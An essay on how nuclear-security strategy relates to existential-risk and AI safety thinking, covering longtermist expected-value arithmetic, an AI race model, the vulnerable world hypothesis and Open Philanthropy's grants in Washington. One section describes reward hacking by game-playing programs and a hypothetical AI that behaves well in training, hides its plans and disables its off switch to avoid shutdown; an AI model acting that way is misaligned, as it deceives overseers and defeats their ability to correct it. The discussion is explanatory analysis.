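Kahn and Bostrom both ranked horrors that others preferred not to rank, and critics accused both of callousness. James Newman, reviewing Kahn's book in *Scientific American*, called it a moral tract on mass murder. *Endgame Philosophy* objects to a chart of world population on which, as Bostrom points out, the world wars and the Holocaust barely show. It also argues that people who commit genocide are trying to remake humanity permanently, so genocide may meet Bostrom's own definition of an existential risk.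 This stretches the definition, which concerns the prospects of humanity as a whole. But Kahn's table helps compare disasters short of extinction, and the critics are right that a threshold at extinction does not.

### What future people add

Suppose a programme cuts the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. The expected number of lives it saves depends on who counts:

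- People alive now: 8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000
- Future people, on Sagan's figure: 500 trillion × 0.0001 = 50 billion

A programme that is certain to save one million people is slightly better than the programme to prevent extinction if only the living count. If future people count too, the programme to prevent extinction is better by 50,000 to one.

Bostrom took the multiplication further in his paper on existential risk as a global priority. A population of one billion, sustained for a billion years with lifespans of about a hundred years, comes to 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives. He explicitly assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and that its value doesn't depend on whether the person already exists. Many people reject the second assumption, because someone who never exists has nothing to complain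 of. Defence planners make neither assumption, since they count only the people their government already has a duty to protect.

The sum can also be wrong even if one accepts the method behind it, and in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* Thorstad tries to show how writers have inflated it. Future people will exist only if humanity survives the centuries in between. Let *v* be the value of the present century and *r* the risk of extinction in every century, and suppose that each century is better than the last by a steady amount. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth *fv/r*, according to a post on the Uehiro Centre's blog. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, removing this century's risk altogether is worth only five times the value of the present century. If it is 1 per cent, removing it is worth a hundred times that value. Harris, in a *Summary*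 of Thorstad's paper on the subject, notes the odd result that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower.

Longtermists can reply that the risk won't stay constant. If humanity is passing through a short dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards, surviving this century secures a very long future, and the expected value of reducing the risk is again very large. But this further claim about history needs its own evidence.

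### When the case needs no longtermism

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists not to base political arguments on the huge number of future lives at stake. Shulman has advised Open Philanthropy and Thornley is an Oxford philosopher, so neither is hostile to longtermism. They worry that a government that accepted such arguments would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would vote that government out.

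They use the method that American regulators apply to roads and pollution instead. They imagine a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that costs less than $400 billion. It includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They assume that it cuts the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

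- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7 per cent a year, as if the whole benefit came after ten years, leaves $646 billion.

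About 80 per cent of that benefit would go to Americans alive today, and that share alone exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

The case therefore does not depend on longtermism, as long as the risk is substantial and spending can reduce it enough. On the cautious figures, the $400 billion package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If it achieved just a tenth of that, only the interests of foreigners and future generations could justify the spending. A defence official who cares only about living Americans could accept every step of the argument, although its method is the cost-benefit analysis used in civilian regulation. American presidents since Reagan have required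 agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules.

Longtermism still affects the order of priorities. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates for this century, which are 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war, 0.1 per cent for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, and 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI. On these estimates, if an AI catastrophe of this kind would also kill most people, AI is twice as likely as nuclear war to cause mass death and a hundred times as likely to destroy humanity's long-term prospects. Someone who accepts these figures could put AI first without longtermism, but longtermism makes the gap much larger.

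The difference between the two kinds of argument also matters for refuges, bunkers in which a few people could survive and rebuild. Refuges would save hardly anyone alive today, so Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually. Shulman and Thornley see some hope in a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, in which 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences.

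### Percentages without a track record

Security analysts usually start with an enemy's capability and intent. They can count its missiles, and they infer its aims from what it says and does. They also have to judge unprecedented events, and vague words have caused them trouble. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, later found that colleagues who had agreed on those words meant anything from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance. He proposed tying such phrases to ranges of numbers.

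Bostrom treats probability as the degree of belief a reasonable observer would have given the available evidence. In his example, even an empty cave is unsafe if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there. He adds that the analysis behind a reassuring estimate may be wrong. Suppose scientists put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their analysis is seriously flawed. If the chance of disaster in that case is one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw adds a one-in-a-million risk, a thousand times the original estimate.

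Expert calculations about a new device can be wrong by more than their stated range, as the Castle Bravo nuclear test showed in 1954. American scientists predicted a yield of six megatons, with a range of four to eight. They assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the explosion. The other contributed too, the bomb yielded 15 megatons, and fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. This case can't establish how often calculations about AI will fail.

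The usual objection goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, where people know the odds, as in a casino, from uncertainty, where they don't. There are no past cases of people building superintelligent machines, so critics say that putting the chance of doom at 10 per cent treats uncertainty as risk. *Endgame Philosophy* makes a related complaint about a "rhetoric of probability", in which Bostrom ranks disasters by likelihood without calculating anything.

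Shulman and Thornley concede that their estimates rest on judgement, and they call those for AI the most speculative. They reply that the figures needn't be accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. That is a good answer about the size of the danger, but a weaker one about their claim that the spending package has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, since no one has data on that either.

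Knight's distinction also separates the three dangers. Pandemics about as bad as COVID-19 have come roughly once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. On those figures, cutting the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points would justify spending $32 billion a year, and the calculation doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented. Researchers can study false alarms and crises that might have led to nuclear war, but they have no full-scale case. For an AI takeover they have only early faults in much weaker systems, so the argument relies more on theory. Putting a number on the theory makes disagreement clearer without adding support for the theory.

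### Enemies, accidents and machines

In nuclear strategy, the enemy has goals and can be frightened. Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, distinguished deterring a direct attack, deterring other extreme provocations with strategic threats, and using limited responses to make aggression unprofitable. All three depend on an opponent who weighs consequences. A Cato Institute essay explains that under mutually assured destruction, each side would still have enough weapons after a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage in return, so each country's cities are in effect hostages for its good behaviour.

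Nuclear planners worried about false alarms and unauthorised launches as well as enemies, and from the 1960s the United States fitted coded locks to many of its weapons. That engineering work resembles AI safety more closely than deterrence theory does.

Biosecurity specialists have to deal with a wider range of causes. Pathogens have escaped from laboratories by accident, and threats of retaliation can't prevent accidents. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill large numbers of people with biological agents but lacked the skill. Threats may also fail to deter attackers who are ready to die. Deterrence still has some use, because a government or a careful terrorist has reason to hold back if investigators can trace an engineered pathogen to its makers. The same analysis applies with little change to a terrorist who asks an AI model for help.

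Misalignment does not require a hostile human. Shulman and Thornley describe how it could arise from ordinary training. Developers write a reward function, a rule for scoring what a system does, and an algorithm adjusts the system to score higher. One program playing Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Another learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game, and kept heading right when researchers moved the coin. Both failures were harmless, but the worry is that a much more capable system with the wrong goal would see that people might correct it, behave well during training, and act on its real goal once they could no longer stop it.

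Retaliation is the part of deterrence that most clearly fails against AI. A machine has no cities or population to threaten. People can threaten to switch it off, but that deters only a system that foresees the punishment and aims to keep running, and being switched off may matter little to one with copies elsewhere. If it does aim to keep running, as Bostrom argued most goals would lead it to, the threat also gives it a reason to hide its plans and disable the switch. A guaranteed second strike doesn't help either, because after a real loss of control there may be nobody able to retaliate and no enemy state to strike, just as no enemy sent the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

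Some parts of deterrence still apply to AI. Isolation, monitoring and limits on access can make an AI system's harmful act fail whether or not threats of punishment influence the system. Governments can also threaten the people and states that build dangerous systems. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal in which states would sabotage one another's bids for AI dominance, relies on such threats.

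Political scientists who study civilian control of armies have a closer model. A government needs an army strong enough to defend it, but such an army can also overthrow it. Peter Feaver's book *Armed Servants* treats this as a problem of delegation, in which soldiers obey partly because they expect civilians to notice and punish disobedience. Rulers who fear a coup divide their commands and promote for loyalty, which weakens the army. AI developers face a similar trade-off when restrictions make a system less useful. The parallel is good, but Bostrom's 2002 passage on superintelligence cites none of this work, so people seem to have noticed it later.

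### A race with a price on caution

Security reasoning fits better when the danger comes from the people building AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The paper assumes, without arguing for it, that this AI may cause a disaster, and examines how competition changes the probability.

Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and an upper limit *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

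Suppose two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, start at complete safety, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.02, its chance of winning rises by about two percentage points, a gain of 0.02. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a 2 per cent risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.01. The gain exceeds the loss, so the team has reason to lower its safety, and its rival has the same reason. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At *s* = 0.5, the gain from another cut of 0.02 has dropped to 0.01 and equals the loss. Both teams stop there, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

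Now let everyone know everyone's capability. A team at 0.8 that faces a rival at 0.5 can afford only as much caution as its lead of 0.3. It sets its safety at 0.3 and wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
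| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Danger falls when skill matters more than corner-cutting (a higher *µ*) and when the teams dislike each other less. It usually rises with the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They were surprised to find that ignorance is safest. This result is at odds with nuclear arms control, where inspections and data exchanges are intended to calm rivals. They also note that the result is hard to act on, because teams that keep secrets find it harder to reach agreements.

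The paper shares its subject with the strategists. Its title page describes it as a model of AI development, its abstract uses the term "arms race", and the outcome resembles a security dilemma. But its seven references are to Good, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and others who write on AI and information hazards, and none is to a strategist. Economists commonly used game theory by then, so the method alone doesn't show that the paper drew on defence analysts.

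The results also depend on the assumption that caution only slows a team down. But an unreliable AI may be useless to its owner, so some safety work may help a team win. Real developers also don't know the value of *s*. Shulman and Thornley also point out that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead. The model explains why people who understand a danger might still take the risk, but the percentages in the table are not predictions about actual companies.

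### Easy nukes

Another of Bostrom's arguments draws more of its reasoning from strategy. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have been lucky not to draw a black one so far.

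Bostrom's main example changes one fact about physics. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. In this scenario, Szilard can't keep the secret, because to persuade other physicists to stay silent he has to tell them why. If the government closes physics departments, the dismissed physicists will wonder what it is hiding, and some will work it out. No one can collect all the world's glass and metal either. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, governments turn to informants, constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions after a few cities are destroyed.

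Nick Bostrom's argument depends on a small group he calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. If one person in ten million belonged to it, a world of eight billion would contain 800. Fear wouldn't reliably deter them, and hundreds of separate attacks could ruin civilisation even though no single bomb could. The more destructive the weapon, the fewer attackers it would take. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but if the same five could release a pathogen that killed billions, a single success could ruin civilisation.

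Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves his "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from acting, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have widely varying motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (1.2 billion people today), or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far below extinction and closer to the disasters that Kahn compared.

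A second example, "safe first strike", draws most clearly on official strategy. Strategists widely believe that the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, when each superpower had forces that could survive an attack, especially submarines. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Citing Schelling, he argues that each side would have feared being disarmed and so had a reason to attack first. This conclusion depends on deterrence theory, whereas the "easy nukes" argument could be made without it, using a cheap and deadly pathogen as the example instead.

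Bostrom also returns to the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the air. Suppose careful work had put the chance at 1 per cent, and settling the question would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. If the air had then ignited, rivalry would have helped to cause a disaster nobody wanted. A company that releases an AI system it doesn't fully trust, because a competitor is close behind, would be in much the same position. The danger in that case would come from misalignment, and the strategist's reasoning would explain why people accepted it.

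Bostrom lists four possible responses: restricting technology, changing the range of human motives, much more effective policing, and effective global governance. He doubts that the first two can do enough. The other two would mean surveillance and something closer to world government, and critics object that these could produce the permanent tyranny existential-risk scholars also fear. The urn metaphor can also mislead, because it implies that a black ball must come up if people keep drawing. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and says other considerations might outweigh it. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own machines. Controls on nuclear material work similarly, by restricting a scarce ingredient.

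### Recovery and the state

Kahn wanted to prepare for the aftermath of nuclear war as well as deter it, and the sociologist Steve Fuller thinks existential-risk scholars should have learned from him. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Fuller argues that humans are not powerful enough to build a weapon that kills everyone, and that they can recover from their mistakes. He compares scholars' attention to unlikely catastrophes with Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation outweighs any doubt that God exists. He would return to Kahn's question of how to rebuild after a war that killed 25 to 50 per cent of the world's people. He says preparing for such a war is useful even if it never comes, and gives the internet as an example.

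The example is weaker than it looks because the builders of the ARPANET, from which the internet grew, mainly wanted to share computers, although Paul Baran at RAND did design a communications network to survive a nuclear attack. Fuller also offers little evidence for his premise that no human invention could kill everyone, which is the point in dispute. The comparison with Pascal works against Bostrom's billionths of a percentage point but not against Shulman and Thornley, who put the average American's risk of dying in one of these catastrophes at about 1 per cent over ten years.

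Existential-risk scholars discuss recovery. Bostrom's classes of existential risk include a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and Shulman and Thornley want refuges. Fuller's complaint is fairer as a point about emphasis, since most of Shulman and Thornley's costed package would prevent catastrophes or contain them early. One reason recovery gets less attention when the subject is AI is that a misaligned system that had taken control would still be there and could stop survivors from rebuilding. After a nuclear war, the bombs have already gone off, and survivors can plant crops once the sky clears.

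Nathan Sears, a political scientist, objected to the security tradition itself. He argued that nuclear war, climate change and AI have made states depend on one another for survival, whether or not they recognise it. He proposed "existential security", the protection of humanity as a whole, as a third approach alongside national security and human security, which concerns the safety of individuals. He thought that treating a threat to everyone as a matter of national security can make it worse, because a state that sees AI as a contest will try to get ahead of its rivals, and their response leaves all of them in more danger.

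The race model makes this argument precise. When two teams know nothing about anyone's capability and *µ* = 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 50 per cent. But defenders of the national-security approach can use the same model to reply that a government that merged its country's competing projects would reduce the number of teams, which usually lowers the danger, and that official secrecy might lower it further. They can also point out that states control the armies, borders and export licences that any agreement would need, and that rival states have signed arms-control treaties because each thought its own security would benefit. Sears's position is closer to Einstein's than to Kahn's. An effective altruist who accepts it could still use a strategist's account of why states race, while rejecting the aim of winning.

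## People, money and institutions linking the two communities

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman cited no strategists in their 2013 paper modelling a race to build AI, but reference lists don't show what people learn from colleagues. By then Jason Matheny, who had calculated the cost of reducing extinction risk in a 2007 paper, had worked in US intelligence for about four years. Donors close to effective altruism later funded security research in Washington, and some of the researchers then took government jobs.

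### Jason Matheny's career

Matheny came to the subject from public health. RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), a biography he supplied to a Senate committee, lists a master's degree in that field and a doctorate in applied economics. This training fits his paper, which uses a health economist's method. According to CSET's *Jason Matheny*, he worked at Oxford University, the World Bank, Princeton, the Applied Physics Laboratory and the Center for Biosecurity before he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. He had worked in biosecurity before intelligence, and it is hard to tell where he got each of his ideas.

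One method clearly passed from IARPA to effective altruists while Matheny worked there. As a programme manager, he ran a tournament that began in 2011, in which thousands of volunteers forecast political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team won it, partly by identifying "superforecasters", people with unusually good records, and combining their estimates. Effective altruists eagerly adopted these techniques, and Open Philanthropy later made forecasting one of its funding areas. But Tetlock had been studying expert judgement since the 1980s, so IARPA's main contribution was to pay for a very large test of an academic's ideas.

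Matheny rose to director of IARPA. In January 2019, after he had left the agency, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with Matheny at its head. Open Philanthropy explained the grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It believed that Matheny shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at the lowest cost, and pointed to his years in global health and to New Harvest, a charity he co-founded to promote alternatives to farmed meat. It had also checked his reputation with leaders in defence and intelligence, who considered him credible.

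Of the seven colleagues Open Philanthropy described, only Helen Toner came from its own staff. William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology, Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy and arms control at the Pentagon, and James Baker had been chief judge of the military appeals court. Effective altruists provided the money and a reason for spending it, but most of the security knowledge came from people with government careers.

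Part of that reason came from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig argued that officials concentrate too much on technological superiority, which is not the same as security. A country ahead of its rivals can still suffer accidents, or what he called emergent effects, which can't be found in any single part of a system. He gave the First World War as an example of such an effect. Open Philanthropy wrote that it shared this view, and that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents or emergent effects. Its examples of emergent effects were arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes.

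This passes the test of explicit acknowledgement, because the case for the grant was that badly advised officials could make AI more dangerous. Security thinking therefore shaped how a funder close to the movement spent its money in Washington. However, Danzig was criticising his own profession's habits, and Open Philanthropy had also paid for outreach about his report, so the two sides were supporting each other's arguments.

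Matheny moved to the White House in March 2021 with three titles that combined technology and national security, and in July 2022 he became president of RAND, where Herman Kahn had worked. Records that the Washington Examiner obtained under freedom-of-information law show that he recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET while in government (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In 2017, two years before CSET existed, he had published *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, which applies the security dilemma to hacking. If he brought an idea to the White House, it probably came from the study of international security.

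The chip controls also fit awkwardly with Open Philanthropy's 2019 warning that the single-minded pursuit of superiority could make accidents and arms races much worse. The controls were meant to keep the United States ahead of China. One reply is that a lead gives time for caution. In the race model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to complete safety, so a larger lead makes disaster less likely. But the same model implies that controls could backfire if they make the rivals more hostile to each other. People from the network who backed the controls were betting, as a strategist might, on which effect would be larger.

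In the other direction, Matheny seems to have brought an interest in rare and extreme disasters into institutions that mostly study more likely ones. Open Philanthropy called him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology, and he spent its later gifts on related research at RAND. It is harder to tell from his jobs how far his colleagues in government came to share that interest.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

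Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), an early case by its staff for work on extreme risks, opens with the examples of a major pandemic and nuclear war. It lists intelligent machines as a conceivable danger, along with engineered pathogens and nanotechnology. The staff had already looked into seven risks separately, including nuclear weapons and biosecurity but not AI.

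Their inquiry, which they called "rather cursory", consisted mainly of conversations with Carl Shulman, then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. They quoted Bostrom at length, including his quotation of Parfit on the two nuclear wars. They guessed that some government bodies were tracking several of these risks but had no sense of how much those bodies spent. Their separate inquiries into nuclear weapons and biosecurity may have involved specialists from those fields, but the general argument, which included AI, came from existential-risk scholars.

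Large grants to security organisations followed, starting in 2017. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, founded in 1998, was well known for exercises such as Atlantic Storm, in which former senior officials played heads of state during a simulated terrorist attack with smallpox. In *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that there had been little recent work on pandemics bad enough to be global catastrophes, and that the centre gave them a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did. The centre planned to spend about a third of its funding and staff time on them. Its annual budget was to grow from $5.3 million to about $8 million, so roughly $2.7 million a year would go to catastrophic risks.

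The centre had relied heavily on US government contracts. About $1.5 million a year of the new money would let its staff stop taking on projects they thought less important, and Open Philanthropy hoped the centre would then make franker recommendations. The grant therefore made the centre slightly less dependent on the state. Open Philanthropy was paying for expertise in outbreaks and trying to direct it towards the worst ones. Its *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* records a second, larger grant.

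The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which the media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded in 2001, works on both nuclear and biological weapons. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the effective altruism movement, supported its biosecurity programme with grants. Jaime Yassif, the programme officer who handled the first of these grants and recommended the Hopkins centre, had earlier advised the US Department of Defense. NTI announced in *NTI Receives Grant to Further Efforts to Counter Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* that she would join it to run projects funded by a new Open Philanthropy grant, including work to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. The two communities were therefore exchanging staff as well as money.

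Matheny could spend the money given to RAND at his own discretion, which showed unusual trust in one person. Open Philanthropy said that his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House had impressed it. According to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, he divided the second gift between training in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for studying China, and research on emerging technology and security. A defence institute might have wanted most of these even if it had no interest in human extinction.

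| Date | Recipient | Sum | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2017 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $16 million over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2017 | Nuclear Threat Initiative, biosecurity | $6 million over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2018 | Nuclear Threat Initiative, biosecurity | $1.9 million over three years | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
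| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| September 2019 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $20.2 million over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Open Philanthropy |
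| 2023 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $10 million over three years | Open Philanthropy |

Other grants included a further $8 million for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme and $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Every grant in the table came after the 2014 page had named intelligent machines as a possible danger, and at least fifteen years after Yudkowsky co-founded his institute. The grants therefore came too late to have started effective altruists' concern about AI, though they may have changed what effective altruists thought should be done about it.

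The funder had also said in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He left in March 2021, and it gave the centre another $38.9 million that August, so by then its support no longer depended on him. Other donors also funded CSET. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $3 million in March 2022 for the centre's project on AI and cybersecurity.

### The older nuclear organisations

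Manhattan Project scientists founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in November 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists. It began among the dissenters of the nuclear age, but has long advised on national security. In May 2026 it published *Converging Risks*, which examines what AI could do to biosecurity, cyber operations, nuclear stability and military decisions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about extreme risks from AI, paid for the report and the meetings behind it. More than 300 people took part in the workshops. FAS states that the views in the report are the authors' own.

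The method came from the security side. The Federation of American Scientists uses what it calls a familiar national-security framework:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

A threat is someone with the intention and the means to do harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the harm happen, and the consequence is the damage. The formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, so a country can reduce its risk by reducing any one of them. A terrorist with an AI model fits the formula easily. An AI system that escapes its operators' control fits less well, because a weakness in their oversight creates the threat, and the authors concede that the boundary between threat and vulnerability may blur. This is a small example of how analysts have to alter a security framework before it can describe a loss of control.

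FAS also sets out the views that AI is overhyped and that it is a powerful but normal technology, and does not commit itself to the more alarming alternative. So the Future of Life Institute's funding did not lead FAS to adopt the Institute's position. It is less clear whether FAS would have taken up the subject without that funding. FAS had an AI policy team that contributed to the report, which suggests that its interest in AI went beyond this one grant, but the workshops and the report depended on outside money.

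The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published existential-risk scholars much earlier, in 2008, when Matheny and two others wrote for it on extinction. In 2015 it ran an essay by Edward Geist, a nuclear-security fellow at Stanford, who doubted the case about AI that Bostrom had made in *Superintelligence*. Bronson and Beard's history came later still, so the claim that the two communities share an origin became prominent well after their members had begun to talk.

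### Fellows in Washington and the charge of undue influence

Open Philanthropy also ran a Technology Policy Fellowship that found people places in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks, and paid for them to work there. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gives the cost of the 2022 group as $2,869,940 in *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. The fellows worked on AI or biosecurity, which Joy had also paired in 2000.

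The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate organisation, does similar work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Open Philanthropy was its first funder and that most of its fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts the seed money at $2.9 million and reports a further $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and Matheny sat on Horizon's advisory board for a time. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress, six with Democratic ones, and others at the Departments of Defense and Commerce and the White House.

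These arrangements became controversial in October 2023, when Politico published an investigation by Brendan Bordelon. According to Fortune's summary (2023), Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows were steering Washington towards long-term risks and away from other problems, to the advantage of the leading AI companies. In December Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, especially for the section that required developers of powerful models to report on their training and safety tests.

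Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the same charge in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). His best evidence was that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the order, and that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee weeks earlier. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023, which matches the total of the two gifts that year.

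Other parts of the letter are weaker. Cruz described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies, but its money comes mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Its link to those companies is that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Cruz also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, though Matheny had stepped down in December 2023. Finally, Cruz presented the order as a continuation of what he considered official censorship of social media, which is a separate accusation.

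The people and organisations he and others criticised have responded. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND exists to research critical topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). RAND also said it had contributed initial recommendations for some provisions. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what fellows do. It does not screen applicants for their views, and some of its fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Buchanan said that he had complied with every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

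Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies that matter to their funders. This objection applies more strongly to Horizon's fellows than to Buchanan. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan while he was at the White House, but the government reimbursed it every month, according to records the Washington Examiner obtained. Horizon can pay its fellows itself, so a congressional office can get an expert for free and has less reason to ask whether it needs one.

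We can't tell from these links which decisions would have been different without them. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Banks is a Republican critic of China and could easily have wanted such a bill anyway. The Examiner also points out that donors often support people who already agree with them. RAND's work on the executive order is better evidence of influence, because the drafts went to the officials who wrote the policy. In that case, an institute with effective altruist money influenced government, whereas critics and admirers of the nuclear analogy usually look for the influence of national-security thinking on effective altruism.

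### Studies of the wider network

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and scholars of existential risk have merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, someone may read the argument that AI poses an existential risk on a forum, get career advice from people who accept it, win a prize for extending it and then take a job advising on policy.

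That account helps explain how a small group became influential, and why its members might find one another's estimates more convincing than outsiders do. It also offers a plausible way the concern could grow without help from security institutions. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe how the community sustains itself, and did not trace each idea to its source. A habit of forecasting that seems to have started on a forum may owe something to IARPA's tournament.

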